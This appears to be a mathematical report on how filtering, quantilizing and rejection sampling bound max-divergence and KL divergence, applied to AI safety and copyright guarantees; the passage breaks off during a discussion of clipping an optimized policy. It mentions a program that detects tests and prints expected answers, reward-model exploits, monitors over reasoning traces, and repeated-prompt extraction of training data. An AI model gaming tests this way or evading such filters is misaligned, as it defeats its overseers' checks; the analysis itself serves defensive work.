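# How far filtering and quantilizing can move a distribution: max-divergence and KL bounds from capped density ratios

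## Density ratios, max-divergence and KL divergence

In many systems that produce text, images or plans, a model proposes outputs and a separate procedure picks which to return. A filter discards outputs that fail a check. Best-of-n sampling draws n outputs, scores them and returns the one with the highest score. A quantilizer ranks the possible outputs by a utility function and samples at random from the top fraction, say the best tenth. These procedures only change the probabilities of outputs the model can already produce, and there are limits to that change. A filter that keeps a fraction p of outputs makes no output more than 1/p times as likely as before, and a quantilizer that samples from the top fraction q makes no output more than 1/q times as likely. Information theory provides measures for stating such limits, chiefly the max-divergence and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence.

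P is the base distribution, which describes outputs before any selection, and Q is the output distribution, which describes what the procedure returns. The density ratio of an output x is Q(x)/P(x), the factor by which selection multiplies the probability of x. A ratio of 3 means x appears three times as often as it would without selection, and a ratio of 0 means the procedure never returns it. A number M is a cap if no output has a density ratio above M.

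Take a base distribution with only five outputs, a to e, which a utility function ranks from a (worst) to e (best). The better outputs are mostly rarer. Suppose some selection procedure turns the base probabilities into those in the third column.

| Output | P (base) | Q (after selection) | Density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.5 |
| b | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1 |
| c | 0.20 | 0.30 | 1.5 |
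| d | 0.06 | 0.12 | 2 |
| e | 0.04 | 0.08 | 2 |

The density ratio of e is 0.08/0.04 = 2. No other output has a higher one, so 2 is a cap for this procedure.

### The largest ratio and the average ratio

The max-divergence of Q from P is the natural logarithm of the largest density ratio:

D∞(Q‖P) = ln max Q(x)/P(x)

For the five outputs it is ln 2, or about 0.693 nats (the nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms; papers that use base-2 logarithms would give the same quantity as 1 bit). The KL divergence is an average where the max-divergence is a maximum. It weights the logarithm of each density ratio by how often the procedure returns that output:

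KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(x) ln [Q(x)/P(x)]

In the example, the terms for a (0.20 × ln 0.5) and for d and e together (0.20 × ln 2) cancel, and b contributes nothing, so the KL divergence equals the term for c, 0.30 × ln 1.5, or about 0.122 nats. The KL divergence can never exceed the max-divergence, because it is an average of the log density ratios and the max-divergence is the largest of them. A cap of M on the density ratio therefore limits both to ln M.

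The two measures belong to one family. For any positive order α other than 1, the Rényi divergence is

D_α(Q‖P) = 1/(α − 1) × ln Σ Q(x)^α P(x)^(1−α)

and the larger α is, the more the largest density ratios dominate the sum. Van Erven and Harremoës (2012), in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, which uses the letters P and Q the other way round, prove that the Rényi divergence never decreases as the order rises, that it tends to the KL divergence as the order approaches 1 from below, and that it tends to the logarithm of the largest ratio as the order goes to infinity. For the five outputs, order 2 gives ln 1.25, about 0.223 nats, which lies between the other two values as it should. The name "max-divergence" comes from work on data privacy, where *Capacity Bounded Differential Privacy* (2019), for instance, uses it for the limit at infinite order. The same family turns up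 in the study of selection: *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives bounds on both KL and Rényi divergence for best-of-n sampling.

Even under very mild selection, the maximum log density ratio (the max-divergence) can be much larger than the average (the KL divergence). *Contraction of Rényi Divergences for Discrete Channels* (2026) considers a small tilt of the base distribution, with density ratios of the form 1 + t·h(x), and finds that as t goes to zero, Rényi divergences of finite order, including KL, shrink like t², while the max-divergence shrinks only like t. If half of the base probability sits on outputs with ratio 1.01 and the other half on outputs with ratio 0.99, the max-divergence is about 0.01 nats and the KL divergence is about 0.00005 nats.

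The gap has no upper limit either. In one of van Erven and Harremoës's examples, written in this report's notation, P is a standard normal distribution and Q has the two-sided exponential density e^(−2|x|). Far from zero the normal density falls much faster, so the density ratio Q/P grows without limit, reaching about 1,000 at x = 6 and more than 10¹³ at x = 10. The Rényi divergence of every order above 1 is infinite, but the KL divergence is only 0.17 nats because Q puts so little probability far from zero.

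### What a cap guarantees

A density ratio concerns single outputs, but people usually worry about whole classes of them: all texts that leak a password, all programs with a security hole. A cap carries over to such classes unchanged. If Q(x) ≤ M·P(x) for every output, then adding up the outputs in any event A gives

Q(A) ≤ M·P(A)

In the five-output example, selection raises the probability of the event "c or e" from its base value of 0.24 to 0.38, a ratio of about 1.58, which is below the cap of 2. Conversely, each single output is also an event, so the largest ratio over events equals the largest ratio over outputs. Van Erven and Harremoës prove this as a theorem, for continuous distributions as well, where the maximum has to ignore sets of probability zero.

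The inequality holds for every event at once, including events nobody has listed or could recognise. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) relies on this to address harms that inspection provably cannot detect, such as a secret message inside an ordinary-looking image. In a synthetic test, one source produces uniformly random 64-bit strings, and a string counts as unsafe if certain secretly chosen positions spell out an m-bit message. The uniform source produces an unsafe string with probability 2^(−m). For m = 16, a procedure with a cap of 4 relative to that source would return one less than once in 16,000 tries, and this bound holds even if nobody knows the positions or the message.

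Privacy researchers reached the same reading earlier. Differential privacy is a standard for algorithms that run on personal data, and it limits how much one person's record can change the distribution of the results. Mironov (2017), in *Rényi Differential Privacy*, points out that the strict form of the standard bounds the max-divergence between the result distributions of any two datasets that differ in one record by ε. Whichever set of results a person considers bad, taking part in the dataset multiplies the chance of a bad result by at most e^ε. The privacy guarantee applies in both directions because either dataset can be the base. A cap on selection limits only how far a probability can rise, so the probability can still fall to zero, as it does when a filter deliberately excludes an outcome.

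A cap on the density ratio limits the probability of an event A only if A is sufficiently unlikely under the base distribution P. If A has probability 0.3 under P, a cap of 4 allows a probability of 1.2, which is no restriction. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) discusses a similar case. It compares a model with a "safe" model that had no access to a given copyrighted text in training. For most prompts, the safe model would be extremely unlikely to reproduce that text. But if the user pastes the text into the prompt and asks for it back, the safe model will also comply, so the bound still holds but doesn't prevent the other model from reproducing the text.

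A bound on the KL divergence alone gives no guarantee of the form Q(A) ≤ M·P(A), because an enormous density ratio on a small share of the outputs adds little to the average log ratio. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) searched for the sequence of tokens (word fragments) that scored highest with a reward model, a program that grades the outputs of a language model. They found one whose log-probability under the chat model Llama 2-chat was about −1,340. A system that behaves like Llama 2-chat 99% of the time and prints this sequence the other 1% has a KL divergence of only 13.35 nats from it, but the density ratio of the sequence is about e^1335. If the max-divergence had been at most 13.35 nats, the probability of the sequence could not have exceeded e^(−1326).

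Bounding an event's probability using KL divergence requires an extra assumption. Vyas and colleagues assume that the logarithm of the density ratio stays within a factor 1 ± ε of its mean except with probability δ. With a KL divergence of k nats, the bound is then Q(A) ≤ e^((1+ε)k)·P(A) + δ. This is little help for the Llama 2-chat mixture, because δ is at least 1% for any ε below about 99, and 1% is already the probability of the sequence in question.

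### Further processing cannot raise either divergence

What a procedure returns is seldom the end of the matter. A script may cut out the last line, a second model may translate it, a reviewer may mark it pass or fail. The data processing inequality covers all such steps. If Y results from X by a fixed process, random or not, then

D(Q_Y‖P_Y) ≤ D(Q_X‖P_X)

for the KL divergence, the max-divergence and the Rényi divergences of every other order, as van Erven and Harremoës prove. For a cap the reason is easy to see. The probability of any result after processing is a weighted sum of the Q(x), with weights that do not depend on whether x came from P or from Q, and each Q(x) is at most M·P(x).

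Suppose a reviewer marks a and b as "poor" and c, d and e as "good". Under P the marks have probabilities 0.70 and 0.30, and under Q they have 0.50 each. The largest ratio drops from 2 to 1.67, the max-divergence from 0.693 to 0.511 nats and the KL divergence from 0.122 to 0.087 nats. A reviewer who merged only d and e, which share the ratio 2, would leave all three figures unchanged. The inequality requires the processing to be fixed, so it does not cover a step that rejects some results and requests new ones, which is a second round of selection.

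Sorting outputs into "in A" and "not in A" is also a fixed process, so the inequality applies to it. Without further assumptions, a KL bound therefore implies that Q(A) is at most (KL + ln 2)/ln(1/P(A)), which shrinks very slowly as A becomes rarer. For the sequence with log-probability −1,340, a KL of 13.35 nats allows a probability of just over 1%, so the mixture with Llama 2-chat comes close to the worst case for that KL.

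### Why the bound should come from the procedure

One could try to find the largest density ratio by computing Q(x) and P(x) for each output. With a plain language model, at least P(x) can be computed, by multiplying the probabilities the model assigns to each successive token. The sampling algorithm of Kalai and colleagues requires such probabilities, because it accepts or rejects a candidate by comparing the probabilities that several models assign to it.

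The access disappears once a model reasons in private before it answers. The same answer y can follow from a great many reasoning traces z, and its probability is a sum over all of them:

P(y) = Σ P(z)·P(y given z)

*Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) sets out this sum and distinguishes it from the probability that the model gives to y when it answers without thinking. That probability is easy to compute, but it cannot replace the sum. The sum cannot be computed term by term because, with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 sequences of length 100, and real traces are far longer. *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (2023) treats averaging over this set as the central technical difficulty of its approach, and *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (2023) describes directly maximising such a sum as generally intractable.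 If the model runs a search or executes a program along the way, the sum must also cover everything the search or program might have returned, which the model's token probabilities do not describe.

Sampling helps estimate the probabilities of common answers. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) draws several traces for the same question and uses them to approximate the distribution of answers. Sampling is much less informative about rare outputs, which safety guarantees often concern. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that ordinary sampling typically yields a lower bound of zero on the probability of a harmful output, because a well-behaved model so seldom produces one. If that probability is the denominator of a density ratio, a lower bound of zero gives no finite upper bound on the ratio.

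The selection rule, by contrast, is something its designer knows. *Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks* (2026) contains a short derivation that uses nothing else. A sampler there marks text with a hidden signature by accepting each candidate either always or with probability e^(−ε), depending on the candidate, and drawing again after a rejection. By Bayes' rule, the density ratio of an accepted output is

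Q(x)/P(x) = Pr[accept given x] / Pr[accept]

The numerator is at most 1. The denominator is an average of numbers that are all at least e^(−ε), so it is at least e^(−ε), and the ratio is at most e^ε. With ε = 0.1, no output becomes more than about 10.5% more likely. P(x) cancels, so the bound is the same whether the candidate is a single word or the last line after an hour of hidden reasoning and tool calls.

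## Conditioning on an event of probability p

A hard filter always accepts or always rejects a given output. Let E be the set of outputs it accepts. Rejection sampling with this filter draws outputs from P until one lands in E, then returns that output. The pass rate p = P(E) is the probability that a single draw lands in E.

An output x in E can come back on the first draw, with probability P(x), or on the second draw after one rejection, with probability (1 − p)·P(x), or on any later draw. Adding up all the possibilities gives

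Q(x) = P(x)·[1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + …] = P(x)/p

The procedure never returns an output outside E, so Q is P conditioned on E, which removes everything outside E from the base distribution and scales up the rest to sum to 1. The density ratio is 1/p for every output in E and 0 for every other output. The series is infinite because the number of draws is unlimited. With a limit, the procedure needs a fallback for when every draw falls outside E, and this changes Q.

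On the five-output base, a filter that accepts only d and e has a pass rate of 0.06 + 0.04 = 0.10. It returns d with probability 0.6 and e with probability 0.4, ten times their base probabilities. The odds of d to e stay at 3 to 2 because a hard filter multiplies the probability of every output it accepts by the same factor.

The expected number of draws per returned output is also 1/p. A hard filter that makes some output a thousand times as likely as before must discard an average of 999 candidates for each one it returns. Classical rejection sampling also links the maximum density ratio to the expected number of draws. Block and Polyanskiy (2023), in *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling*, credit the method to von Neumann (1951) and describe it as a way to turn draws from a base distribution into a draw from a chosen target. It requires an upper bound M on the density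 ratio of target to base, and accepts each candidate with probability equal to its ratio divided by M. Accepted candidates then follow the target exactly, and each draw is accepted with probability 1/M. If the target is P conditioned on E and M is 1/p, the method is the same as the hard filter, because it accepts every candidate inside E and none outside.

### Every order gives ln(1/p)

The largest density ratio is 1/p, so the max-divergence is ln(1/p). Every returned output has the same log ratio, so the KL divergence is ln(1/p) too. For a Rényi divergence of order α, the sum in the definition becomes

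Σ (P(x)/p)^α · P(x)^(1−α) = p^(−α) · P(E) = p^(1−α)

where x runs over E. Its logarithm is (1 − α)·ln p, and the factor 1/(α − 1) turns this into −ln p, whatever α is. Van Erven and Harremoës give this as their first example and point out that the factor 1/(α − 1) is what removes the dependence on the order.

For the filter that accepts d and e, the max-divergence and the KL divergence are both ln 10, about 2.303 nats. Accepting c as well raises the pass rate to 0.30 and lowers both divergences to 1.204 nats. If the filter accepts only e, the pass rate is 0.04 and both divergences are 3.219 nats.

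Conditioning on E has the smallest possible divergence among procedures that always return something from E. Any such procedure raises the probability of E from p to 1, so if we sort its outputs into "in E" and "not in E", the divergence of the sorted results is exactly ln(1/p) at every order. By the data processing inequality, the divergence before sorting is at least as large. For example, a procedure that returns d and e with probability 0.5 each has a KL divergence of 2.323 nats and a max-divergence of 2.526 nats, both above the minimum of 2.303.

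### Only conditioning makes the orders agree

The five-output procedure with density ratios from 0.5 to 2 had a KL divergence of 0.122 nats and a max-divergence of 0.693 nats. The two divergences differ for every selection procedure except one equivalent to a hard filter. Van Erven and Harremoës prove that if the max-divergence is finite, the Rényi divergence is the same at all orders only if Q is P conditioned on some event.

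Their proof uses Jensen's inequality. If f is a strictly concave function, the average of f(t) is smaller than f of the average of t, unless t is constant. Let r(x) be the density ratio Q(x)/P(x). Since Q(x)^α P(x)^(1−α) equals Q(x)·r(x)^(α−1), the Rényi divergence depends only on an average, under Q, of a power of the density ratio:

D_α(Q‖P) = 1/(α − 1) × ln Σ Q(x)·r(x)^(α−1)

Now take two orders with 1 < α < β and set s = (α − 1)/(β − 1), which lies between 0 and 1. Then r^(α−1) is the s-th power of r^(β−1), and raising to the power s is strictly concave. Jensen's inequality gives

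Σ Q(x)·r(x)^(α−1) ≤ [Σ Q(x)·r(x)^(β−1)]^s

Taking logarithms and dividing by α − 1 gives D_α ≤ D_β. Let S be the set of outputs that Q can return. The two divergences are equal only if r has a single value c on S. In that case Q(x) = c·P(x) on S, and summing over S gives 1 = c·P(S). So c = 1/P(S), and Q is P conditioned on S.

For an order α below 1, the relevant power function is convex, which reverses the inequality. Dividing by α − 1, which is negative, reverses it back. The KL divergence and the max-divergence follow as limits.

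For example, the divergence of order 2 is the logarithm of the average density ratio under Q, and the divergence of order 3 is half the logarithm of the average squared ratio under Q. They are equal only if the average squared ratio equals the square of the average ratio, which means the ratio has zero variance. For the five-output procedure with ratios from 0.5 to 2, the average ratio is 1.25 and the average squared ratio is 1.825, which is more than 1.25² = 1.5625. The divergences are therefore 0.223 nats at order 2 and 0.301 nats at order 3.

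Requiring the max-divergence to be finite rules out cases where divergences of different orders are equal only because they are all infinite, as happens at all orders above 1 for the normal and two-sided exponential distributions. A procedure with a capped density ratio always has a finite max-divergence.

By the theorem, a KL bound of ln M for a procedure with cap M is exact only when the output distribution Q is the one a hard filter with pass rate 1/M would produce. If the KL divergence equals ln M, then so do the max-divergence and the Rényi divergences of every order in between. By the equality case of Jensen's inequality, Q is then P conditioned on an event of probability 1/M.

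The max-divergence reaches ln M much more easily than the KL divergence does, since a single possible output with density ratio M is enough. In the procedure with ratios from 0.5 to 2, outputs d and e reach the cap of 2, so the max-divergence equals its bound of ln 2. The KL divergence is 0.571 nats below the same bound. Filters that accept the same output only sometimes usually have this kind of gap too.

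### What a tight cap implies for one kind of harm

Even where both divergences equal ln(1/p), the resulting bound on a given harm can be far too high. Let A be the set of harmful outputs. After a hard filter,

Q(A) = P(A ∩ E)/p = [P(A)/p] × (share of A that passes)

where the share is P(A ∩ E)/P(A). The cap replaces the share by 1 and leaves the bound P(A)/p. This bound is exact only if the filter accepts all of A, apart from outputs of probability zero.

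Suppose 1 candidate in 100,000 is harmful and the pass rate is 0.02. The bound is then 0.00001/0.02 = 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000. Counting candidates shows where the number comes from. The procedure examines 50 candidates on average for each output it returns, and the expected number of harmful ones among them is 50/100,000, or 1/2,000. It cannot return a harmful output unless it has drawn one, so the probability of returning one is at most 1 in 2,000. The actual rate depends on how the filter treats harmful candidates:

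| Share of harmful candidates that pass | Harm rate among returned outputs |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 2,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 20,000 |
| 2% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 2,000,000 |

In the third row, the filter rejects 98% of harmful candidates but leaves the harm rate unchanged, because it also rejects 98% of everything else. A hard filter lowers the harm rate only if harmful candidates pass less often than candidates in general.

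The case in the first row is plausible. Suppose a filter keeps programs that pass a set of tests, and the harm is a program that detects the tests and prints the expected answers. Every such program passes. If 2% of all candidates pass and 1 candidate in 100,000 is a program of this kind, then so is 1 returned program in 2,000.

When P(A) is at least p, the bound is at least 1 and rules nothing out. This happens with very selective filters. If only 1 candidate in 1,000,000 passes and 1 in 100,000 is harmful, there are ten times as many harmful candidates as accepted ones, so these two rates alone cannot rule out that every returned output is harmful. In the five-output example with d and e accepted, the event "c or e" has base probability 0.24, so the bound is 2.4. Its actual probability after filtering is 0.4, because e passes and c does not.

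No number below 1/p can cap the ratio for all events, because the ratio is exactly 1/p for every event inside E. A tighter bound requires knowledge about the particular harm. For example, if we can show that at least 90% of harmful candidates fail the filter, we can divide the bound by ten.

### A copyright filter that uses the pass rate

Vyas and colleagues apply the 1/p calculation in CP-k, their algorithm for preventing a generative model from reproducing copyrighted training data. They split the training data in two and train a model on each half. If each copyrighted work appears in only one half, one of the two models has never seen it and can serve as the safe model for that work. A further model, which may have trained on all the data, supplies the candidates, so its distribution is P. CP-k draws y from P and accepts it only if

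log₂ [P(y)/S(y)] ≤ k

for both half-data models S. If y fails, it draws again. For a given prompt the verdict depends only on y, so this is a hard filter.

The guarantee takes two steps. Every accepted output satisfies P(y) ≤ 2^k·S(y), and conditioning on acceptance divides P(y) by the pass rate p. Together they give

Q(y) = P(y)/p ≤ (2^k/p)·S(y)

The max-divergence of the output distribution from the safe model S is therefore at most k + log₂(1/p) bits, or k·ln 2 + ln(1/p) nats, where k is the threshold in bits and p is the pass rate. The cap 1/p instead limits how far the output can move from P, the model that supplied the candidates. The term log₂(1/p) is exact because conditioning multiplies the probability of every accepted output by 1/p. The whole bound is exact if some accepted output lies at the threshold for one of the safe models.

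Lowering the threshold k also lowers p, so it does not necessarily tighten the guarantee. Vyas and colleagues mention the heuristic of setting k at the median of the log ratio, so that half of the candidates pass and the second term is one bit. They also measure how much the filter alters the model by the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. For CP-k this distance from P is exactly 1 − p, the share of candidates that the filter rejects.

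One test of the filter used a diffusion model, which makes an image by removing noise in many small steps. The training data were CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, plus many copies of two other images that stood in for copyrighted works. The copies made up about 2% of the data. Without the filter, the model reproduced both images. With a threshold of k = 500, the pass rate was 0.965, and none of 2,000 filtered images copied either work. Conditioning on passing the filter adds only log₂(1/0.965), or about 0.05 bits, to the threshold of 500.

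Even a factor of 2^500 can give a useful guarantee. Vyas and colleagues estimate that a safe model would produce a particular CIFAR-10 image with probability about 2^(−7680), so multiplying by 2^500 still leaves a bound far below 2^(−7000). This bound covers only exact copies. The set of all recognisable near-copies has a larger probability under the safe model, which they do not estimate. They applied the threshold to the full sequence of noisy images, because the probability of the final image alone is a sum over all the sequences that end in it. By the data processing inequality, the bound also holds for the final image.

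In this experiment, the density ratio relative to P is capped at 1/0.965, or about 1.036. This cap alone would have allowed the two copied images to become slightly more frequent. They disappeared because their log ratios formed a separate cluster above the threshold, so almost no samples of them passed the filter.

### Criticism of the copyright guarantee

The pass rate depends on the prompt and can be tiny for exactly the prompts that matter, which weakens the guarantee. Cohen (2025) proves this in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* for CP, a related algorithm by Vyas and colleagues that makes each output's probability proportional to the smaller of the probabilities the two half-data models assign to it. Cohen constructs a training method that stores each work under a description of its ideas, which copyright does not protect, and returns the work when a prompt matches the description.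 Suppose only one work in the data fits the prompt. The half-data model trained on this work returns it with certainty, while the other model gives it a very small probability, say 10^(−12). The smaller of the two is then 10^(−12) for the work and zero for everything else, so after CP rescales these numbers to sum to 1, the work has probability 1.

This is consistent with the guarantee. The output distribution is the second model conditioned on outputting the copyrighted work. That event has probability 10^(−12), so the KL divergence and the max-divergence are both ln 10^12, about 27.6 nats, and the bound on copying is 10^(−12)/10^(−12) = 1. Cohen notes that with a fixed threshold, as in CP-k, the same construction can produce a model that sometimes never finishes. If the model generates only the stored work and the filter always rejects it, the pass rate is zero and the loop never ends.

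Even with a small bound on every prompt, users can extract training data by repeating prompts. Cohen describes a model that answers each of a series of numbered prompts with a 0 or a 1. The safe model is a fair coin, and the actual model leans slightly towards the corresponding bit of its training data. With a bound of 0.1 bits per prompt, the actual model can give the correct bit with probability 0.536. A user who repeats a prompt 5,000 times and takes the majority answer has less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting that bit wrong, and can recover the training data by doing this for every prompt. Van Erven and Harremoës show that divergences add up over independent outputs, so 5,000 answers with a bound of 0.1 bits each have a total bound of 500 bits.

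Cohen also reviews some experimental evidence. Li, Shen and Kawaguchi attacked a version of CP-k for image models by sending the same prompt many times and keeping the result most similar to a target work. With the work's original caption as the prompt, the rate of infringing results rose from 0.40% for a single attempt to 13.64%. With specially optimised prompts, it rose from 8.52% to 77.36%. Cohen finds the single-attempt rates more damaging than the increase, since the prompts contained nothing that copyright protects. CP-k fixes the threshold k, but the version they tested kept a fixed percentage of the candidates, those with the lowest log ratios. A fixed percentage limits how far the output can move from P but sets no limit in advance on its distance from the safe model, and Cohen notes that the CP-k theorem does not apply to this version as it stands. Cohen still considers the results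 strong evidence of weaknesses in CP-k.

Lawyers have objected to using a safe model as the comparison. Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that someone who copies a work cannot defend themselves by saying they would otherwise have copied it from somewhere else. Cohen agrees that this defence fails, and attributes any remaining protection to the low probability of producing a similar work at all. Elkin-Koren and colleagues object more broadly that copyright cannot be reduced to a stability condition of this kind. Cohen calls this a straw man, since a mathematical guarantee can be useful without capturing all of copyright law. Cohen does accept their practical worry that large training sets contain many copies and derivatives of the same work, so the supposedly safe model may have been trained on it too.

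Cohen proposes training the model with differential privacy, so that the limit applies to the training process and covers everything a user later does with the model, including any number of prompts. If the strict form of the standard holds with parameter ε, the probability of copying is at most (e^ε·N + 1)·β, where N is the number of copyrighted works to which the training data give access and β bounds the user's probability of copying a work when the model has had no access to it. The theorem requires that each copyrighted work be the source of at most one item in the training data. Cohen thinks meeting this requirement is feasible, though expensive, for tens of thousands of items, but hopeless for the data needed to pre-train a large general-purpose model.

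## Filters that accept an output only some of the time

Many filters sometimes accept and sometimes reject the same output. A language model acting as a judge may pass an answer on one run and fail it on the next. A monitor may read a model's private reasoning and reject answers whose reasoning looks suspicious, so the same answer can pass with one reasoning trace and fail with another. An engineer may keep only the designs that later succeed in a test whose outcome depends partly on luck.

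One calculation covers all these cases. Let a(x) be the probability that the filter accepts output x. For the judge, this is the chance that it passes x. For the monitor, it is the share of traces leading to x that pass, with each trace weighted by how often the model produces it. For the engineer, it is the chance that design x passes the test. Such a filter is a soft filter, and a hard filter is the special case where a(x) is always 0 or 1.

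### The density ratio is a(x)/p

A single draw returns x if the base distribution produces x and the filter then accepts it, which has probability P(x)·a(x). Adding this up over all outputs gives the pass rate:

p = Σ P(x)·a(x)

If each verdict depends only on the current draw, and the procedure draws until something passes, the same series as for a hard filter gives

Q(x) = P(x)·a(x)/p

The density ratio is therefore a(x)/p. Since a(x) is at most 1, no output becomes more than 1/p times as likely. We can use this cap without knowing a(x). For the monitor, computing a(x) would mean summing over every trace that leads to x, but we can estimate p by counting how often candidates pass.

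The two divergences follow directly. Write sup a for the largest acceptance probability of any output that P can produce, and E_Q for an average over returned outputs. Then

D∞(Q‖P) = ln(sup a / p)

KL(Q‖P) = ln(1/p) − E_Q[ln(1/a)]

The max-divergence and the KL divergence are both at most ln(1/p), as for a hard filter. The max-divergence equals ln(1/p) only if sup a = 1, meaning that the filter accepts some outputs with probability 1 or arbitrarily close to 1. The KL divergence equals ln(1/p) only if a(x) = 1 for everything the procedure returns, which makes the filter hard.

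Suppose a judge passes good outputs with probability 0.8 and bad ones with probability 0.05, and that 10% of the base distribution is good. The pass rate is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.125, so the cap is 8. The true density ratio is 0.8/0.125 = 6.4 for good outputs and 0.05/0.125 = 0.4 for bad ones. Of the returned outputs, 64% are good and 36% are bad. The bounds compare with the true values as follows:

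| Measure | Bound from p alone | True value | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest density ratio | 8 | 6.4 | |
| Max-divergence (nats) | 2.079 | 1.856 | 0.223 |
| KL divergence (nats) | 2.079 | 0.858 | 1.221 |

Most of the KL slack comes from the bad outputs, which make up about a third of what the procedure returns. For each of them, the value of ln(1/a) that enters the average is ln(1/0.05), or about 3 nats.

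The slack can be as large as the bound itself. Suppose the engineer keeps a design only if an unrelated lottery ticket wins, which happens one time in 1,000. Every design then has a(x) = 0.001, so the pass rate is 0.001 and the cap is 1,000, but the kept designs have the same distribution as before. More generally, multiplying every a(x) by the same constant multiplies p by that constant and leaves Q unchanged. If a coin toss discards half of the outputs that pass the judge, the pass rate falls to 0.0625 and the cap from p alone rises to 16. A designer who knows about the coin knows that sup a is at most 0.5 and can use the cap 0.5/0.0625 = 8 instead.

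Replacing the cap of 8 with 6.4 requires a proof that no output passes with probability above 0.8, and knowing how the judge behaves on typical outputs is not enough. Suppose the judge always accepts one bad output whose base probability is one in a million. The pass rate stays at 0.125 to five decimal places and the KL divergence hardly changes, but this output becomes 8 times as likely. Tests on ordinary outputs would almost never include it. The 0.8 limit is much easier to prove for a coin flip in the designer's own code than for a language model.

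For a class of harmful outputs A, the formula from hard filters carries over, with an average acceptance probability in place of the share that passes:

Q(A) = P(A) × (average of a over A) / p

The average weights each output in A by its base probability. If harmful outputs look good to the judge and pass with probability 0.8, they become 6.4 times as frequent.

### Discarding the verdict creates the slack

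A soft filter is a hard filter on a larger object. Suppose the procedure records the verdict next to each candidate. It then draws pairs such as "good, pass" or "bad, fail", and accepts a pair exactly when the verdict is "pass". For the judge, the four kinds of pair have these probabilities:

| Pair | Before selection | After selection | Density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| good, pass | 0.080 | 0.64 | 8 |
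| good, fail | 0.020 | 0 | 0 |
| bad, pass | 0.045 | 0.36 | 8 |
| bad, fail | 0.855 | 0 | 0 |

Every pair that survives has a density ratio of 1/p = 8, so the divergence between the two distributions of pairs is ln 8 at every order, as it is when conditioning on any event of probability p. The user receives only the output. Dropping the verdict merges "good, pass" with "good, fail", which lowers the ratio for good outputs from 8 to 0.64/0.10 = 6.4. It also merges the two kinds of bad pair, which gives bad outputs a ratio of 0.36/0.90 = 0.4. Dropping the verdict is a form of processing, so by the data processing inequality of van Erven and Harremoës it cannot raise a divergence of any order.

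The KL divergence of the output-verdict pairs equals the divergence of the outputs plus the average divergence of the verdict given the output. Output x passes with probability a(x) before selection and with certainty after it, so the divergence of the verdict given x is ln(1/a(x)). Averaging this over the returned outputs gives E_Q[ln(1/a)], the slack in the formula. The same argument applies to the monitor if the pair consists of an answer and its reasoning trace, and the verdict depends on both. The KL divergence of these pairs is exactly ln(1/p), and the divergence of the answers alone cannot be larger.

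Running the judge a second time on accepted outputs gives a tighter KL bound. The share that passes again, s, estimates the average of a(x) over the returned outputs, which in the example is 0.64 × 0.8 + 0.36 × 0.05 = 0.53. The Rényi divergence of order 2 is the logarithm of the average density ratio under Q, so it equals ln(s/p) = ln 4.24 = 1.445 nats. The KL divergence cannot exceed the divergence of order 2, so the second run lowers the KL bound from 2.079 to 1.445 nats without anyone labelling outputs as good or bad. The second run does not lower the cap, because one rare output with a(x) = 1 has almost no effect on s.

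This check needs a second verdict that is independent of the first, given the output. A judge that sees only the output can easily be run again to get one. A monitor that reads the reasoning would need a new reasoning trace that happens to end in the same output. If the verdict depends on an event in the world, that event usually can't be repeated.

### Every distribution under the cap comes from some soft filter

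Instead of starting with a filter and asking what distribution it produces, one can choose the distribution first. Von Neumann's rejection sampler does this. For a target distribution T and an upper bound M on T(x)/P(x), called the envelope constant, it is the soft filter with

a(x) = T(x) / [M·P(x)]

Its pass rate is 1/M, and the returned outputs follow T exactly.

A soft filter with pass rate p never raises a density ratio above 1/p and, conversely, every distribution whose density ratios are at most 1/p comes from some soft filter with pass rate p. The pass rate alone therefore implies the cap and nothing more. Someone who knows only that 12.5% of candidates pass cannot rule out any distribution whose ratios are at most 8, from the base distribution itself to the base distribution conditioned on an event of probability 0.125.

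In the five-output procedure, the density ratios range from 0.5 to 2. Dividing them by M = 2 gives acceptance probabilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 for outputs a, b and c, and 1 for d and e. Half of all draws pass. The average of ln(1/acceptance probability) over returned outputs is 0.571 nats, which equals the gap between the KL divergence and its bound of ln 2. An envelope of M = 4 gives the same output distribution but halves every acceptance probability. The procedure then needs twice as many draws, and the cap computed from the pass rate is 4, twice the true maximum ratio.

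In learning theory, these same distributions are called σ-smooth. As Block and Polyanskiy explain, a distribution is σ-smooth if its density ratio to a base distribution is at most 1/σ. In smoothed online learning, an opponent chooses the examples a learner has to classify, but must draw each one from a σ-smooth distribution. By the converse, the opponent can use exactly the distributions that someone could produce by drawing examples from the base distribution and keeping a share σ of them, by any rule.

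If the ratio of target to base has no upper limit, no soft filter with a positive pass rate can produce the target exactly. For example, no such filter can turn normally distributed candidates into an exact two-sided exponential distribution. Block and Polyanskiy's approximate sampler truncates the target to the region where the ratio is at most some M, then samples from what remains. For this pair, an M of about 1,000 removes only the part of the target beyond ±6, about 6 millionths of its probability.

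### Clipping an optimized policy

Truncation removes the outputs whose probability has risen most, which may be the ones someone optimized the system to produce. Clipping instead keeps these outputs at a reduced probability. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) uses clipping to decide how far an agent may depart from behaviour with a known level of risk.

They start from two policies, where a policy is a probability distribution over actions that may depend on the context, such as a user's question. The safe policy has an acceptable rate of violations. The optimized policy has had training for higher reward, but nobody has yet established how risky it is. Their constrained policy is

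constrained(x) = min[optimized(x), β·safe(x)] / ψ

where β is a positive threshold and ψ is the sum of the minima over all actions, so that the probabilities again add up to 1.

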